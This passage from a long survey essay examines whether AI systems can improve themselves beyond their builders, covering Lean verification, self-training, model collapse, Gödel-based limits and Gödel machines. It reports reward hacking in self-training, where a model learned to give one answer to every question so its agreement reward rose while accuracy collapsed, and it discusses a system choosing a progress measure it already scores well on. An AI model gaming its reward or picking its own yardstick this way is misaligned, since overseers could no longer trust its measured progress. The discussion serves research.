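According to Torres's summary, Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any claim that Lean has checked a theorem. Computers can largely settle two of them: does the code compile, and does it prove the theorem that was announced? The other two still require some trust: does the formal version mean what mathematicians intended, and does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

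Definitions are probably the weakest point. If a library defined "simple group" wrongly, everything that used the definition would carry the error. The kernel would still accept the theorems, because they would be correct theorems about something else.

The axioms have to be consistent, since a contradiction among them would make every proof worthless. The hardware also has to run the kernel correctly. A memory fault could in principle make a computer accept a bad proof, but the same fault is very unlikely to recur on dozens of machines, so repeated checking protects against this kind of error.

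The paper that accompanies a formal proof needs separate checking. In *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*, Cole (2026) reports that Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich found mismatches between papers and code in work from OpenAI, Axiom Math and others. Leonardo de Moura, who co-founded the organisation that develops Lean, told Cole that mistakes in stating a problem are serious, but that differences between the paper's argument and the code's matter less. Vechev's group has built HumanLean, a tool to produce formal versions that people can read. The group tested it on nine papers, and human reviewers found no mismatches.

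In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examine OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up, and find that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument, so Lean's acceptance of the result doesn't show that the written argument was right. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in the worst case, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Translation can still work well in ordinary cases, and a mismatch in the argument does not refute the theorem that Lean checked.

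A later proof that imports the Lean theorem builds on exactly what the kernel verified, but one that borrows a lemma from the written paper has no such guarantee, even if the paper is advertised as checked in Lean.

### When a model checks itself

Most fields have no kernel, and the simplest substitute is to have a model criticise and revise its own answer. Bentley DeVilling tested this in *The Mirror Loop* (2025) with three language models on arithmetic, programming, explanation and reflection tasks. Each model revised its answer over ten rounds. Without outside help, the text changed 55% less from one round to the next in the late rounds than in the early ones. In other runs, which included a single verification step in the third round, the amount of change rebounded by 28%, and the answers kept changing afterwards.

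The study measured how much the text changed, not whether it improved. A model that has found the right answer should stop changing it, so a decline in changes is not in itself a failure. The decline is worrying because other work found that models largely fail to correct their reasoning without external feedback, which means an answer can stop changing while it is still wrong. Researchers seem to have concluded that models need such feedback. Chen and colleagues observe that almost all the new systems in their survey base their criticism on an external signal, such as running the code or looking up a source, and that papers on unaided self-correction have become rare.

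Training a model on its own assessments can make matters worse by reinforcing its mistakes. One common method samples many answers to a question and rewards those that agree with the majority. Suppose only two answers are plausible and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. The majority among 101 samples is then right about 98% of the time, and training on it helps. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and training makes the model give the wrong answer more confidently.

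In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), by Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues, a model trained with this kind of reward at first improved about as much as one trained on correct answers. With longer training, its reward kept rising but its accuracy collapsed, because it had learned to give the same final answer to almost every question, which guaranteed perfect agreement. Self-assessment can therefore bring out ability that a model already has, but it cannot distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one.

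### Model collapse and retained data

Model collapse is a related failure that doesn't require any single false belief. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model on text, trained its successor on the model's output, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first. Later generations produced nonsense, and by the ninth, a passage about medieval architecture had become a list of jackrabbits.

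*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* isolates one cause in a simple model. Each generation draws N samples from a set of possible outputs, and the frequencies in the sample become the next generation's probabilities. An output that doesn't appear in the sample can't reappear in later generations. On average, diversity (the chance that two random outputs differ) is multiplied by 1 − 1/N each generation. It halves in about 69 generations with 100 samples and about 6,900 with 10,000, so this effect alone is slow when samples are large.

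The usual reply is that collapse depends on throwing the old data away. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They proved that, for linear regression, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replaces the old. If the new data is added to the old instead, the error added by each generation shrinks in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the error of the first generation. Their experiments with language models and image models showed the same contrast. Shumailov and colleagues had also found much less damage when they kept 10% of the original data.

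Retained data seems to prevent collapse, at least in these settings, so collapse is not a strong argument against self-improvement in general. But avoiding collapse only keeps a model from getting much worse. Old data also can't correct a false claim about something the data doesn't cover, and a system that has gone beyond its builders will have made many such claims.

### Whether closed training can improve a model

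The paper by Hector Zenil and colleagues makes a more general argument about closed training. Suppose a successor model R learns to imitate samples from its predecessor Q. Its expected loss is H(Q) + KL(Q‖R), where H(Q), the entropy of Q, doesn't depend on R. The loss is lowest when R is an exact copy of Q, so any improvement has to come from something other than imitation, such as a verifier.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 80%. If it is repeatedly trained on finite samples of its own answers, chance eventually leaves only one of the two. Neither has an advantage, so the right answer is the one that remains with probability 20%. With a sound verifier, every answer that enters the training data is right from the first round.

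A verifier with even a slight bias can be worse than none. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 20% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. A learned judge prone to the same mistake accepts the wrong answer 95% of the time and the right one 90% of the time. Each round of training on accepted answers multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 0.95/0.90. After 50 rounds, the model gives the right answer less than 2% of the time.

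Zenil and colleagues also examine how much outside information a loop needs. In their model, each generation mixes a share of correct outside data with the current model's own distribution. In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, they argued that such a loop must degenerate as the outside share goes to zero. They corrected this in the revised version, because the total amount of correction matters more than the share in any one round. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only a hundredth of the original error remains after 99 rounds, and the error continues towards zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. A system could therefore keep reducing its share of outside data and still correct itself fully, provided the share doesn't shrink too quickly.

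Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 language models, with up to 35 billion parameters, on predicting symbols generated by simple programs. Over 24 symbols, even the best model did 4.5 bits worse than a method that counted how often each symbol had appeared, and the median model did 36.5 bits worse. The researchers take this as evidence that training on prediction alone does not produce a general method for finding the mechanism behind data. The test doesn't show what happens when a model trains on its own verified output.

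The argument about imitation is correct but has limited reach, because few serious proposals for self-improvement rely on imitation alone. Zenil and colleagues don't count a loop as closed if its output is tested with a proof checker or the rules of a game, so their conclusion doesn't cover the systems in mathematics. It applies mainly to fields where the output is evaluated by a model much like the one that generated it.

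The argument is little help in the cases between these. A model's own judgment can contain real information, as a majority vote does when the right answer is the most common one. Whether a loop improves then depends on how often the judge is right where the generator is wrong, which has to be measured.

### Repairing a library

Since some errors will get through, a system that accumulates results needs ways to find and remove them. Adding verifiers helps to the extent that they miss different errors. If two verifiers each miss 10% of errors, 1% will get past both if their misses are independent, and 5% will if half of each one's misses are shared. Operators can estimate the overlap by planting known errors and counting how many both verifiers miss, though this covers only the kinds of errors people think to plant. A proof checker, an experiment or a model with different training data is likely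 to add more than another copy of the same verifier.

Removing an error also requires a record of which earlier results each entry used, what produced the entry and which version of the verifier accepted it. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) describes a dependency graph of this kind for formal mathematics. When an entry turns out to be false, the system can follow the graph forwards and withdraw everything that depended on it. The withdrawn results are unsupported but not necessarily false, so the system can restore any that it manages to derive another way. Programs called truth maintenance systems have worked this way since the 1970s.

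Sometimes a statement is true but its proof is faulty. Prove2Me keeps statements and proofs in separate files, so a new proof can replace a bad one without affecting the results that cite the statement. Axiom's repair of the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem likewise left the classification intact.

Regular re-checks limit how far an error spreads before anyone finds it. If the number of results that depend on a false entry doubles every five days, an entry with one dependent will have four after 10 days and 64 after 30. Running the same verifier again would catch only its random errors, so a re-check should use an improved verifier or new evidence where possible. Re-checking a whole formal library after someone fixes a kernel bug is practical, since checkers took only minutes to check even the Riemann proof. Where a check means repeating an experiment, it makes sense to start with the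 entries that have the most dependents.

Trained models are much harder to repair than libraries. Deleting a false entry does not remove its influence on a generator that has already trained on it, and the generator's weights don't record which entry caused which change. The reliable remedy is to retrain without the entry, starting from a copy saved before it was added. This is rarely urgent if the verifier is sound, because the affected generator wastes attempts but cannot get a false result accepted. If the verifier is a learned judge that also trained on the false entry, the judge and every result it has accepted since then must be withdrawn too.

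## What fixed rules allow and what they exclude

Even an error-free library contains only what its rules allow. If a system starts with fixed axioms and adds a statement only when it follows from those axioms and earlier entries, then everything it will ever accept already follows from the axioms alone. Logicians call the set of all statements that follow from the axioms their deductive closure. In that sense, the builders settled what the library could contain before the system proved anything.

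This is the strongest argument for a ceiling, and it is true that a system can't go beyond what follows from its rules. But Turing's reply to Lovelace also applies here. Builders who know the rules don't see everything that follows from them, so a system can still exceed its builders.

The rules of Go fit on a page. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, surrounded stones come off the board, no move may recreate an earlier position, and the player who controls more of the board wins. These rules determine who wins from every position if both sides play perfectly. In principle, anyone could find the winner by working backwards from finished games, where the score decides the result. One move before the end, the player whose turn it is can win if any available move leads to a winning score. Repeating this step eventually reaches the empty board. But the standard board has about 2 × 10^170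 legal positions, so nobody can finish the calculation, and a person can know all the rules and still play badly.

AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned from the rules of Go and games against itself, surpassed the best human players without changing any rules. The rules still limited what it could achieve, because it could never learn to beat a perfect opponent from a position that was lost under them, but that limit was far above its builders' level of play.

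Some fixed rules have few enough consequences to work out in full. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta finished calculating that checkers is a draw with perfect play, so no later program can do better than a draw against a perfect opponent. The room for improvement under fixed rules therefore depends on how much of what follows from them people have not yet worked out.

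### Whether a program can produce a better one

Some arguments for a ceiling on self-improvement apply to programs in general. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, collects several, including an attempted proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve problem X. If it rewrites itself and the new version solves X, then the original could solve X after all, because the rewriting was part of its solution.

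The argument uses "can solve" in two senses. A chess program may lose to a grandmaster today and win after a month of training itself. If its ability today includes everything it could eventually train itself to do, then it was always able to win, and training added nothing. But that conclusion depends only on how we define "ability". The program still plays much better after the month of training, and the argument sets no limit on how much better it can get.

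Another argument uses algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A program cannot print another program much more complex than itself, because running the first is one way to describe the second. Yampolskiy cites a proof by Matt Mahoney that applies this to self-improvement. The nth version of a self-improving program can be specified by the first version and the number n, which adds about log₂ n bits. The millionth version can therefore be only about 20 bits more complex than the first, apart from a small overhead. Yampolskiy concludes that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

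But this measure ignores running time. A program that plays perfect Go by working backwards from every finished game might take a page of code, so perfect play has very low complexity, even though the program would never finish its first move. A bound on this measure doesn't limit skill in any sense that matters here, because perfect play is barely more complex than the rules.

Yampolskiy also discusses physical limits on computation, which do apply to any real system. But he concludes that present systems are probably very far from them, and that a system approaching them would look superintelligent to people.

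### What Gödel's theorems exclude

In mathematics, some truths lie outside the closure. Kurt Gödel showed this with two theorems published in 1931. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove, and it cannot prove its own consistency. The theorems apply to systems whose axioms a computer could list, including Lean.

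Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, describes where the gap between what is true and what the axioms can prove begins. If some number has a property that a calculation can check, Peano arithmetic can prove that such a number exists, because the proof only has to present the number and the calculation. Other statements claim that every number has such a property. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A single counterexample would disprove such a statement, but a true one might have no proof from the chosen axioms. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of this kind, so before November 2026 nobody could rule out that it was true but unprovable in Lean.

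The continuum hypothesis is an example of this limit. It says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they can neither prove nor refute it, so a prover restricted to those axioms could work forever without settling it.

Some philosophers have drawn the further conclusion that people can always outdo machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* traces the best-known version to a 1961 paper by J. R. Lucas. For a consistent formal system, Gödel's method produces a sentence the system cannot prove. Lucas argued that a person can see that this sentence is true, so no machine is equivalent to a human mind. Roger Penrose later defended related arguments. If Lucas and Penrose were right, a system with fixed rules would always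 miss something its builders could see.

The main difficulty is that the person has to know that the system is consistent. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that much itself. A person may have good reason to believe that a simple set of axioms is consistent, but perhaps nobody has any idea whether a program with millions of lines of code is. Raatikainen's *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments* raises another problem, that a machine has no single Gödel sentence of its own, so it is unclear what "out-Gödeling" a particular machine would mean. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem* goes further and argues that Lucas's way of outdoing every machine would lead him into inconsistency.

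Gödel himself drew the weaker conclusion that either the mathematical output of an idealised human mind exceeds that of any machine, or some mathematical truths are beyond even that mind. Koellner shows that one can prove this disjunction rigorously under natural assumptions about truth and provability. Under the same assumptions, results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson rule out a proof of the first alternative. Gödel believed the first alternative but didn't think he could prove it.

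This debate concerns idealised minds with unlimited time, so it has little bearing on whether a system can outdo the mathematicians who built it. Those mathematicians also work from axioms, and they derive far fewer of the consequences than the system can. If they have a good reason to accept a new axiom, they can give the system the axiom and the reason. Incompleteness limits what a system can prove from fixed axioms, but it doesn't exempt the builders from that limit.

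### Adding trust one step at a time

Gödel's second theorem suggests a way to extend any set of axioms. Someone who relies on Peano arithmetic presumably believes that it is consistent, and can add its consistency as a new axiom. The enlarged system cannot prove its own consistency either, so they can add that too, and so on. Turing studied sequences of this kind in his doctoral dissertation, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938). The sequences can continue past every finite step. One can combine the systems from steps 1, 2, 3 and so on into a single system, numbered ω, and then add the consistency of that system at step ω + 1.

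Turing proved that for every true statement of Goldbach's form, some such sequence proves it by step ω + 1. In 1962 Solomon Feferman extended the result to every true statement of arithmetic. His sequences are longer, and each step adds the stronger axiom that whatever the current system proves about particular numbers is true. It seems, then, that a system could reach every truth of arithmetic by repeatedly adding axioms about the truth of what it proves.

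The difficulty is choosing the sequence. Stating that a system is consistent requires describing its axioms, and the same axioms can have many descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing’s and Feferman’s Results on Recursive Progressions* gives a simple way to exploit this, which can be illustrated with Goldbach's conjecture. Suppose a program lists the axioms of Peano arithmetic as usual, but checks one more even number after each axiom. If it ever finds a counterexample to the conjecture, it adds 0 = 1 to the list.

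If the conjecture is true, the list contains exactly the usual axioms. The claim that the list is consistent implies the conjecture, because a counterexample would add a contradiction to the list. Adding this claim as an axiom therefore gives a short proof of the conjecture. But because of how the list is described, nobody has a reason to accept the axiom unless they already know that no counterexample exists.

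Turing saw this himself, and Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, quotes his remark that the completeness theorem "as usual is of no value". Turing's example was Fermat's Last Theorem, which his method could prove if it was true, but only by assuming its truth in the choice of sequence. Feferman's proof is much harder, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it is circular in the same way, since recognising a suitable sequence is at least as hard as recognising that the statement is true. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) describes the result as a dramatic illustration of how much depends on how one describes a theory, even when the axioms stay the same.

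If a system follows one fixed recipe for adding axioms, a program could list every axiom it would ever add, and Gödel's theorems would apply to the whole list. The same goes for any fixed amendment procedure that runs without outside input. To get past every such limit, the system would need a source of new axioms that no program could reproduce, and nobody knows whether people are such a source.

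In practice, mathematicians do extend their axioms. Walsh reports that the axiom systems that arise naturally in mathematics can be ranked by strength, so that for any two of them, the consistency of one implies that of the other. Any two of the strong extensions of set theory that mathematicians study agree on every arithmetic statement they both settle, even when they contradict each other about infinite sets. This suggests that a self-improving system that chose stronger axioms with good judgment would be unlikely to reach false conclusions about whole numbers.

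But logicians can construct artificial systems that break the pattern, and nobody has a precise definition of "natural" that excludes them. The builders therefore cannot write the required judgment down as a formal rule. They could train a model to imitate it, but they would lose the guarantee that makes formal proof so useful for accumulating results.

### Revision within one class of tasks

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves that a system cannot change which tasks are computable for it by rewriting the program that does the improving. He starts with a resource A, such as a database the system can consult. The class C(A) contains every yes-or-no task that some program with access to A can answer correctly for every input, however much time and memory it takes.

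Suppose a system revises its solver, evaluator and improvement method, and a program with access to A can carry out each revision. An ordinary program with access to A could then simulate the whole process, including the revisions, and settle any task that the evolving system settles. Every such task was therefore in C(A) from the start. In particular, self-revision cannot produce a system that determines, for every program, whether that program eventually stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

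The classes are so broad that the result rules out little of practical interest. A home computer from the 1980s, given unlimited storage and time, is in the same class as the best current AI model. If human reasoning is computable, the builders are in that class too.

Lu states that his theorem sets no limit on practical growth. His example is an agent that has a slow method for answering a certain kind of question and keeps a table of the answers it works out. The table can grow forever, so the agent can answer more and more questions quickly, but the class of tasks it can settle never changes. He adds that the theorem cannot show that future gains will be small, or that useful research needs human guidance.

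He also tested a small program that revised its own strategy for asking questions. In the larger of two versions of the task, the frequent inputs changed halfway through. Averaged over the learning period after the change, the revised program had established the right answer for 50% of inputs, compared with 9% for a program that kept its old strategy. Self-revision clearly helped in this case, but a simple method that started afresh each time reached 53% and looked at about one sixty-fifth as many samples.

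Computability is a more serious obstacle for a system that needs to be certain of its own abilities. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines general intelligence as performance on a specified range of tasks within specified resources. Rice's theorem states that no program can determine, for every program, whether its behavior has a given non-trivial property. Majumdar uses the theorem to conclude that no procedure can identify all and only the generally intelligent agents from their descriptions, and that self-improvement plans that rely on such a procedure are ill-posed.

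Few plans require a system to judge every possible successor. A sound check is enough, even if it rejects many good successors. The result also assumes an unlimited range of tasks. With a finite list of tasks and a time limit for each, a tester could in principle run the agent on all of them. Majumdar accepts that agents can keep improving on the tasks people observe.

### What thinking can add to information

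Another ceiling argument comes from information theory. Let W be some fact about the world, X the data a system has about it, and Y anything the system computes from X. The data-processing inequality states that

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. However clever the computation, its output cannot contain more information about W than the data did.

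Suppose a coin lands heads either 50% or 60% of the time, with both possibilities equally likely. After 100 tosses, the best possible guess about which coin it is will be wrong about 16% of the time. A superintelligence that saw only those tosses would do no better than a competent statistician. With 1,000 tosses, either would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

A believer in self-improvement can reply that much of what people don't know already follows from what they know. The number 2^67 − 1 determines its factors, so in information theory Cole gave his audience no new information when he presented them, but they took him years to find. In Shannon's theory, a fact counts as known once it follows from other known facts, which makes sense only for a reasoner with unlimited computing power.

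Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of information for reasoners with limited computing power. Given some data and a time limit, they look for the program that minimizes its own length plus the number of bits needed to specify the data with its help. They call the length of this program epiplexity, and it measures the structure that the reasoner can learn. The remaining bits are the part that looks random to the reasoner. Both amounts depend on the time limit, so the same data can contain a lot of structure for one reasoner and only noise for another.

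Under this measure, computation can create information. One proof uses pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random key into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from a truly random one. With unlimited time, a reasoner could try every key, so the string would contain no more information than the key, but for a fast program almost every bit of the string is new. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody had proved when Finzi and colleagues wrote.

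A string that looks random doesn't help a learner, so the more relevant question is whether computation can create structure. Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off and change according to a simple rule about their neighbours. They started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row. With rule 15, the models quickly learned everything there was to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving as they used more computing power, because the rule produces patterns that are complicated but partly predictable. The three rules are about equally short, so a rule's length doesn't indicate how much a limited learner can learn from its output.

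The theory is weaker for structure than for randomness. Finzi and colleagues prove only that learnable structure can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the size of the data, which is very slow. Their evidence for larger amounts of structure comes from experiments. They also warn that a model can learn a lot of structure that is useless for a given task. Still, their account explains how a program like AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, can start with a few rules and end up with megabytes of strategy.

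*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) makes a similar point about physics. It discusses predictive V-information, which measures only the information that an observer with limited modelling power can use to make predictions. Computation can increase it by making hidden structure explicit, even though computation cannot increase Shannon information.

### Where experiments are necessary

The reply is right about mathematics, where the axioms already contain the information a closed loop needs. But the argument still holds in empirical science, where the system's data may be compatible with several different worlds.

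Lu states that if two situations produce the same observations but require different answers, no rule that uses only those observations can be right in both. Suppose a drug is either safe or harmful for people with a rare gene, and everything known so far would look the same either way. The system could not find out which is true by thinking longer, generating synthetic data or proving more theorems. It would need an observation that comes out differently in the two cases.

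Sometimes only a person has the missing information. Lu considers a person who privately chooses between two goals. A system that can't tell which goal the person chose can't guarantee success, but one truthful message is enough for it to pursue the goal without further help. So a system can need outside information without needing continuous supervision.

A system may need very little information if it starts with the form of the answer. In one of Lu's examples, a hidden rule assigns yes or no to every whole number. The system is told that the rule adds certain of the number's last three binary digits and assigns yes if the sum is odd, but it isn't told which digits. Only eight rules are possible, so the answers for three well-chosen numbers identify the right one, and the system can then answer correctly for every whole number. The numbers 1, 2 and 4 are enough, but 3, 5 and 6 are not,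 because the answers for 3 and 5 determine the answer for 6.

Better reasoning can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. If a scientist has 1,000 possible explanations and can find experiments that each rule out half of those remaining, ten experiments are enough. Testing the explanations one at a time could take 999. Reasoning can also get more out of old observations. Johannes Kepler, for example, used Tycho Brahe's earlier measurements to work out that Mars moves in an ellipse. Nobody knows how many discoveries of this kind remain in existing data.

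At some point, however, the system has to wait for experimental results. Cao and Yang (2026) point out in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that a biological hypothesis may take months of experiments to test, and a drug candidate may take years of clinical trials. A system that thinks a thousand times faster than its builders would still have to wait for patients to recover or relapse. It could run many trials at once, but only if it had the laboratories, money and permission. The builders face the same limits, so a system with equal access to experiments could still overtake them by choosing and interpreting experiments better. If the fixed rules prohibit experiments, the system could overtake its builders only in work for which existing information is enough.

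### Concepts that the rules leave out

A system may have all the information it needs but lack the concepts to use it. Suppose two drugs are harmless separately but dangerous together, and the fixed rules allow only models that add up each drug's effects. The data may show the danger, but no permitted model can express it. More data or computing power would only help the system find the best permitted model, which would still miss the danger.

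Cao and Yang call the difficulty of inventing and keeping new concepts the vocabulary gap. They give a definition of when a new concept is worth adding. Let L(π) be the length needed to define the concept π. For each task f, let L_old(f) be the length of the shortest solution the system can find within its search budget without π, and L_new(f) the length with π. If it can't find a solution, the length is infinite. The concept has to meet two conditions:

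- It pays for itself: L(π) + Σ L_new(f) < Σ L_old(f), where the sums run over a whole family of tasks.
- It extends what is feasible: for some tasks, L_old(f) is infinite and L_new(f) is finite.

If a definition takes 200 symbols and shortens 50 solutions by 10 symbols each, it saves 300 symbols. The two conditions are awkward to combine, because a single task that was infeasible before makes the right side of the first condition infinite. The comparison is more informative if the sums include only tasks that were already feasible. But the basic idea is sound, and it explains why general lemmas are more useful than specific ones.

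In formal mathematics, this gap is mostly practical. Lean lets users define new concepts, and each definition in effect abbreviates a longer expression in the original language, so fixed axioms exclude few concepts outright. But a system that never invents definitions will miss many statements, because without definitions those statements would be unmanageably long, as Mathlib's entries are when fully expanded.

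Cao and Yang argue that current AI systems mainly recombine concepts that people have supplied. They ask whether a model that had never encountered mathematics would invent the concept of number after seeing five apples, seven chairs and three people, and they say that no current system does anything like this. Their argument is conceptual, so it doesn't establish how large the gap is. They acknowledge that DreamCoder and similar programs invent reusable functions, but they regard these as limited exceptions because people supply the programming language, the range of tasks and the evaluator.

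The comparison with people may be too demanding. Few scientists introduce a concept as important as number or entropy, and those who do usually inherit most of their vocabulary. A system could exceed its builders by using existing concepts much better than they do, as the recent proofs in mathematics suggest. The vocabulary gap matters more for the claim that a system could keep improving indefinitely, since old concepts may eventually stop producing much of interest.

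### Ideas and objectives that outlive their tests

A system gains nothing from inventing a concept if it then discards it. Cao and Yang call the difficulty of judging new concepts the verifier gap. Slow experiments are part of this difficulty, but people at least know what result they are waiting for. It is harder to judge a concept that may be valuable mainly for questions nobody can yet ask.

Suppose a concept takes 100 hours to develop and saves three hours on each problem that uses it. If the system evaluates it on 20 current problems, it saves only 60 hours and seems not worth developing. If the concept later leads to a new field with 200 such problems, it saves 600 hours. Bernhard Riemann described his geometry of curved spaces in 1854, and Albert Einstein used it for his theory of gravity six decades later. An evaluator that scored ideas in 1860 by how well they predicted physical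 measurements would have given Riemann's geometry a score of zero.

Cao and Yang suggest keeping a variety of explorers who can pursue apparently useless ideas until a use appears, much as curiosity-driven scientists do. This would help, but far more of these ideas stay useless than become important, which is easy to overlook because people forget the ones that led nowhere. Keeping them all would make the library harder to search, so the system would still need a way to decide how long to keep each idea.

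A fixed evaluator can also hide the need for a new concept by rewarding small improvements to an old one. Ancient astronomers described the planets' motions with circles that moved around other circles. With enough circles, this method can approximate any closed orbit to any desired accuracy. A system rewarded only for accuracy could keep raising its score by adding circles forever, without having to investigate what makes the planets move. A reward for short descriptions would favour Kepler's ellipse, but even that would not direct the system to look for a force.

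Objectives can become outdated in the same way. Counting arithmetic operations was a good way to compare algorithms when arithmetic took most of a computer's time. On modern hardware, moving data often takes longer, which is one reason the recent Fourier transform result will change little in practice. A system told to minimise operations could keep producing correct theorems and algorithms with fewer operations after the question had lost most of its practical importance. Its results would still pass every check, because the checks test only whether they are correct.

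Cao and Yang conclude that an open-ended system should be able to change both its goals and its measure of progress as its concepts change. That would remove one limit, but it would let the system choose a measure on which it already does well. The builders could require every change of objective to pass a fixed test, but that test would also depend on the concepts they had when they wrote it.

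## Checking changes to the system and to its own tests

A proof checker checks a finished object, but when a system proposes a new version of itself, the verifier has to judge a program by what it will do on tasks that nobody has set yet. Mistakes also do more damage, because a bad version goes on to propose, and perhaps approve, the versions after it.

### Rewriting only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that decides such questions by mathematical proof. A Gödel machine starts with one program that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about its environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward it can expect over its lifetime. It then works as follows:

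1. The searcher writes a candidate program that would change the machine's code, along with a proof about that candidate.
2. The proof has to establish that running the candidate at a stated time gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and searching further.
3. If the proof succeeds, a short routine checks that the stated time has not already passed.
4. The machine runs the candidate, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

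In step 2, the utility of leaving the code alone includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. A proof that the machine should switch now therefore also proves that it shouldn't wait for a better one. Schmidhuber calls a rewrite proved useful in this way globally optimal, given the axioms and assuming they are consistent. The proof also covers later rewrites, because the value of a new version includes the value of the changes it will make.

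Some of these proofs could be short, since the machine only has to show which utility is larger, without calculating either. If a quick rewrite doubles the speed of a routine that the machine will use for years, the benefit may be easy to prove. Most valuable improvements are harder to prove. To prove that a new training method makes a model better at designing drugs, the machine would need axioms about how drugs act in patients, but researchers who choose training methods have only experimental evidence. The axioms can express uncertainty as probabilities, but someone still has to supply a set of possible environments that includes the real one.

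Finding the proofs is also slow. The initial searcher divides its time among programs that write proofs, giving less time to longer programs. In a language with ten instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10^20 of the time. The machine can replace this searcher with a better one, but it must first use the existing searcher to find a proof that justifies the replacement.

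*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) explains why a Gödel machine would miss infinitely many real improvements even with unlimited time. Suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually gives the right answer to a given question and 0 otherwise. If the current program runs forever, any program that gives the right answer is an improvement, but proving this requires a proof that the current one never stops. By working through all possible proofs, a computer could list every improvement the machine can prove. No computer can list all true improvements, because the list would reveal which programs never stop. If the machine missed only finitely many, someone could complete the list by adding them, so it must miss infinitely many.

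Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people can't do much either. But people often adopt changes on good evidence that falls short of proof. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) says practical systems have done this too, using statistical tests in place of Schmidhuber's proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, keeps changes based on benchmark results.

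### Trusting a successor that uses the same rules

A system that insists on proof has another problem, which comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it compactly:

if Σ ⊢ (Prov(X) → X), then Σ ⊢ X.

Löb showed that a proof system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic can prove "if this system proves X, then X is true" only when it can also prove X itself. For example, let X be 0 = 1. "If this system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to a claim that the system is consistent, so a system that proved this claim would also prove 0 = 1.

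Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequence for self-improvement in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an agent "tiles" if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. Suppose an agent acts only after proving that an action is safe, and is considering a faster successor that uses the same rule and axioms. The agent can prove that the successor will act only on a proof of safety. To approve the successor, it must also prove that any action the successor proves safe is safe. It can't predict which actions the successor will prove safe, so it needs this for every action. By Löb's theorem, an agent that could prove this could also prove that every action is safe, including harmful ones.

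The agent therefore cannot approve even an exact copy of itself this way, although it already relies on the same axioms for its own decisions. A Gödel machine has the same problem when the value of a rewrite depends on the correctness of proofs that the new version has not yet found.

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor weaker axioms by working down a sequence of systems like Feferman's. Each system has an axiom that everything the previous system proves is true, so an agent that uses system 100 can approve a successor that uses system 99. But each successor can prove less than its predecessor, and after 100 successions no weaker system is left in the sequence.

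Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) takes a different approach. It distinguishes what is true from what an agent is entitled to assert, and uses this notion of assertibility to build formal systems that can affirm a form of their own soundness. Self-modification is harder, because the first agent has to vouch in advance for every judgment its successor might make. Weaver's solution lets the successor think but not act. He suggests that for a machine that edits its own code, this could mean limiting which parts it may rewrite.

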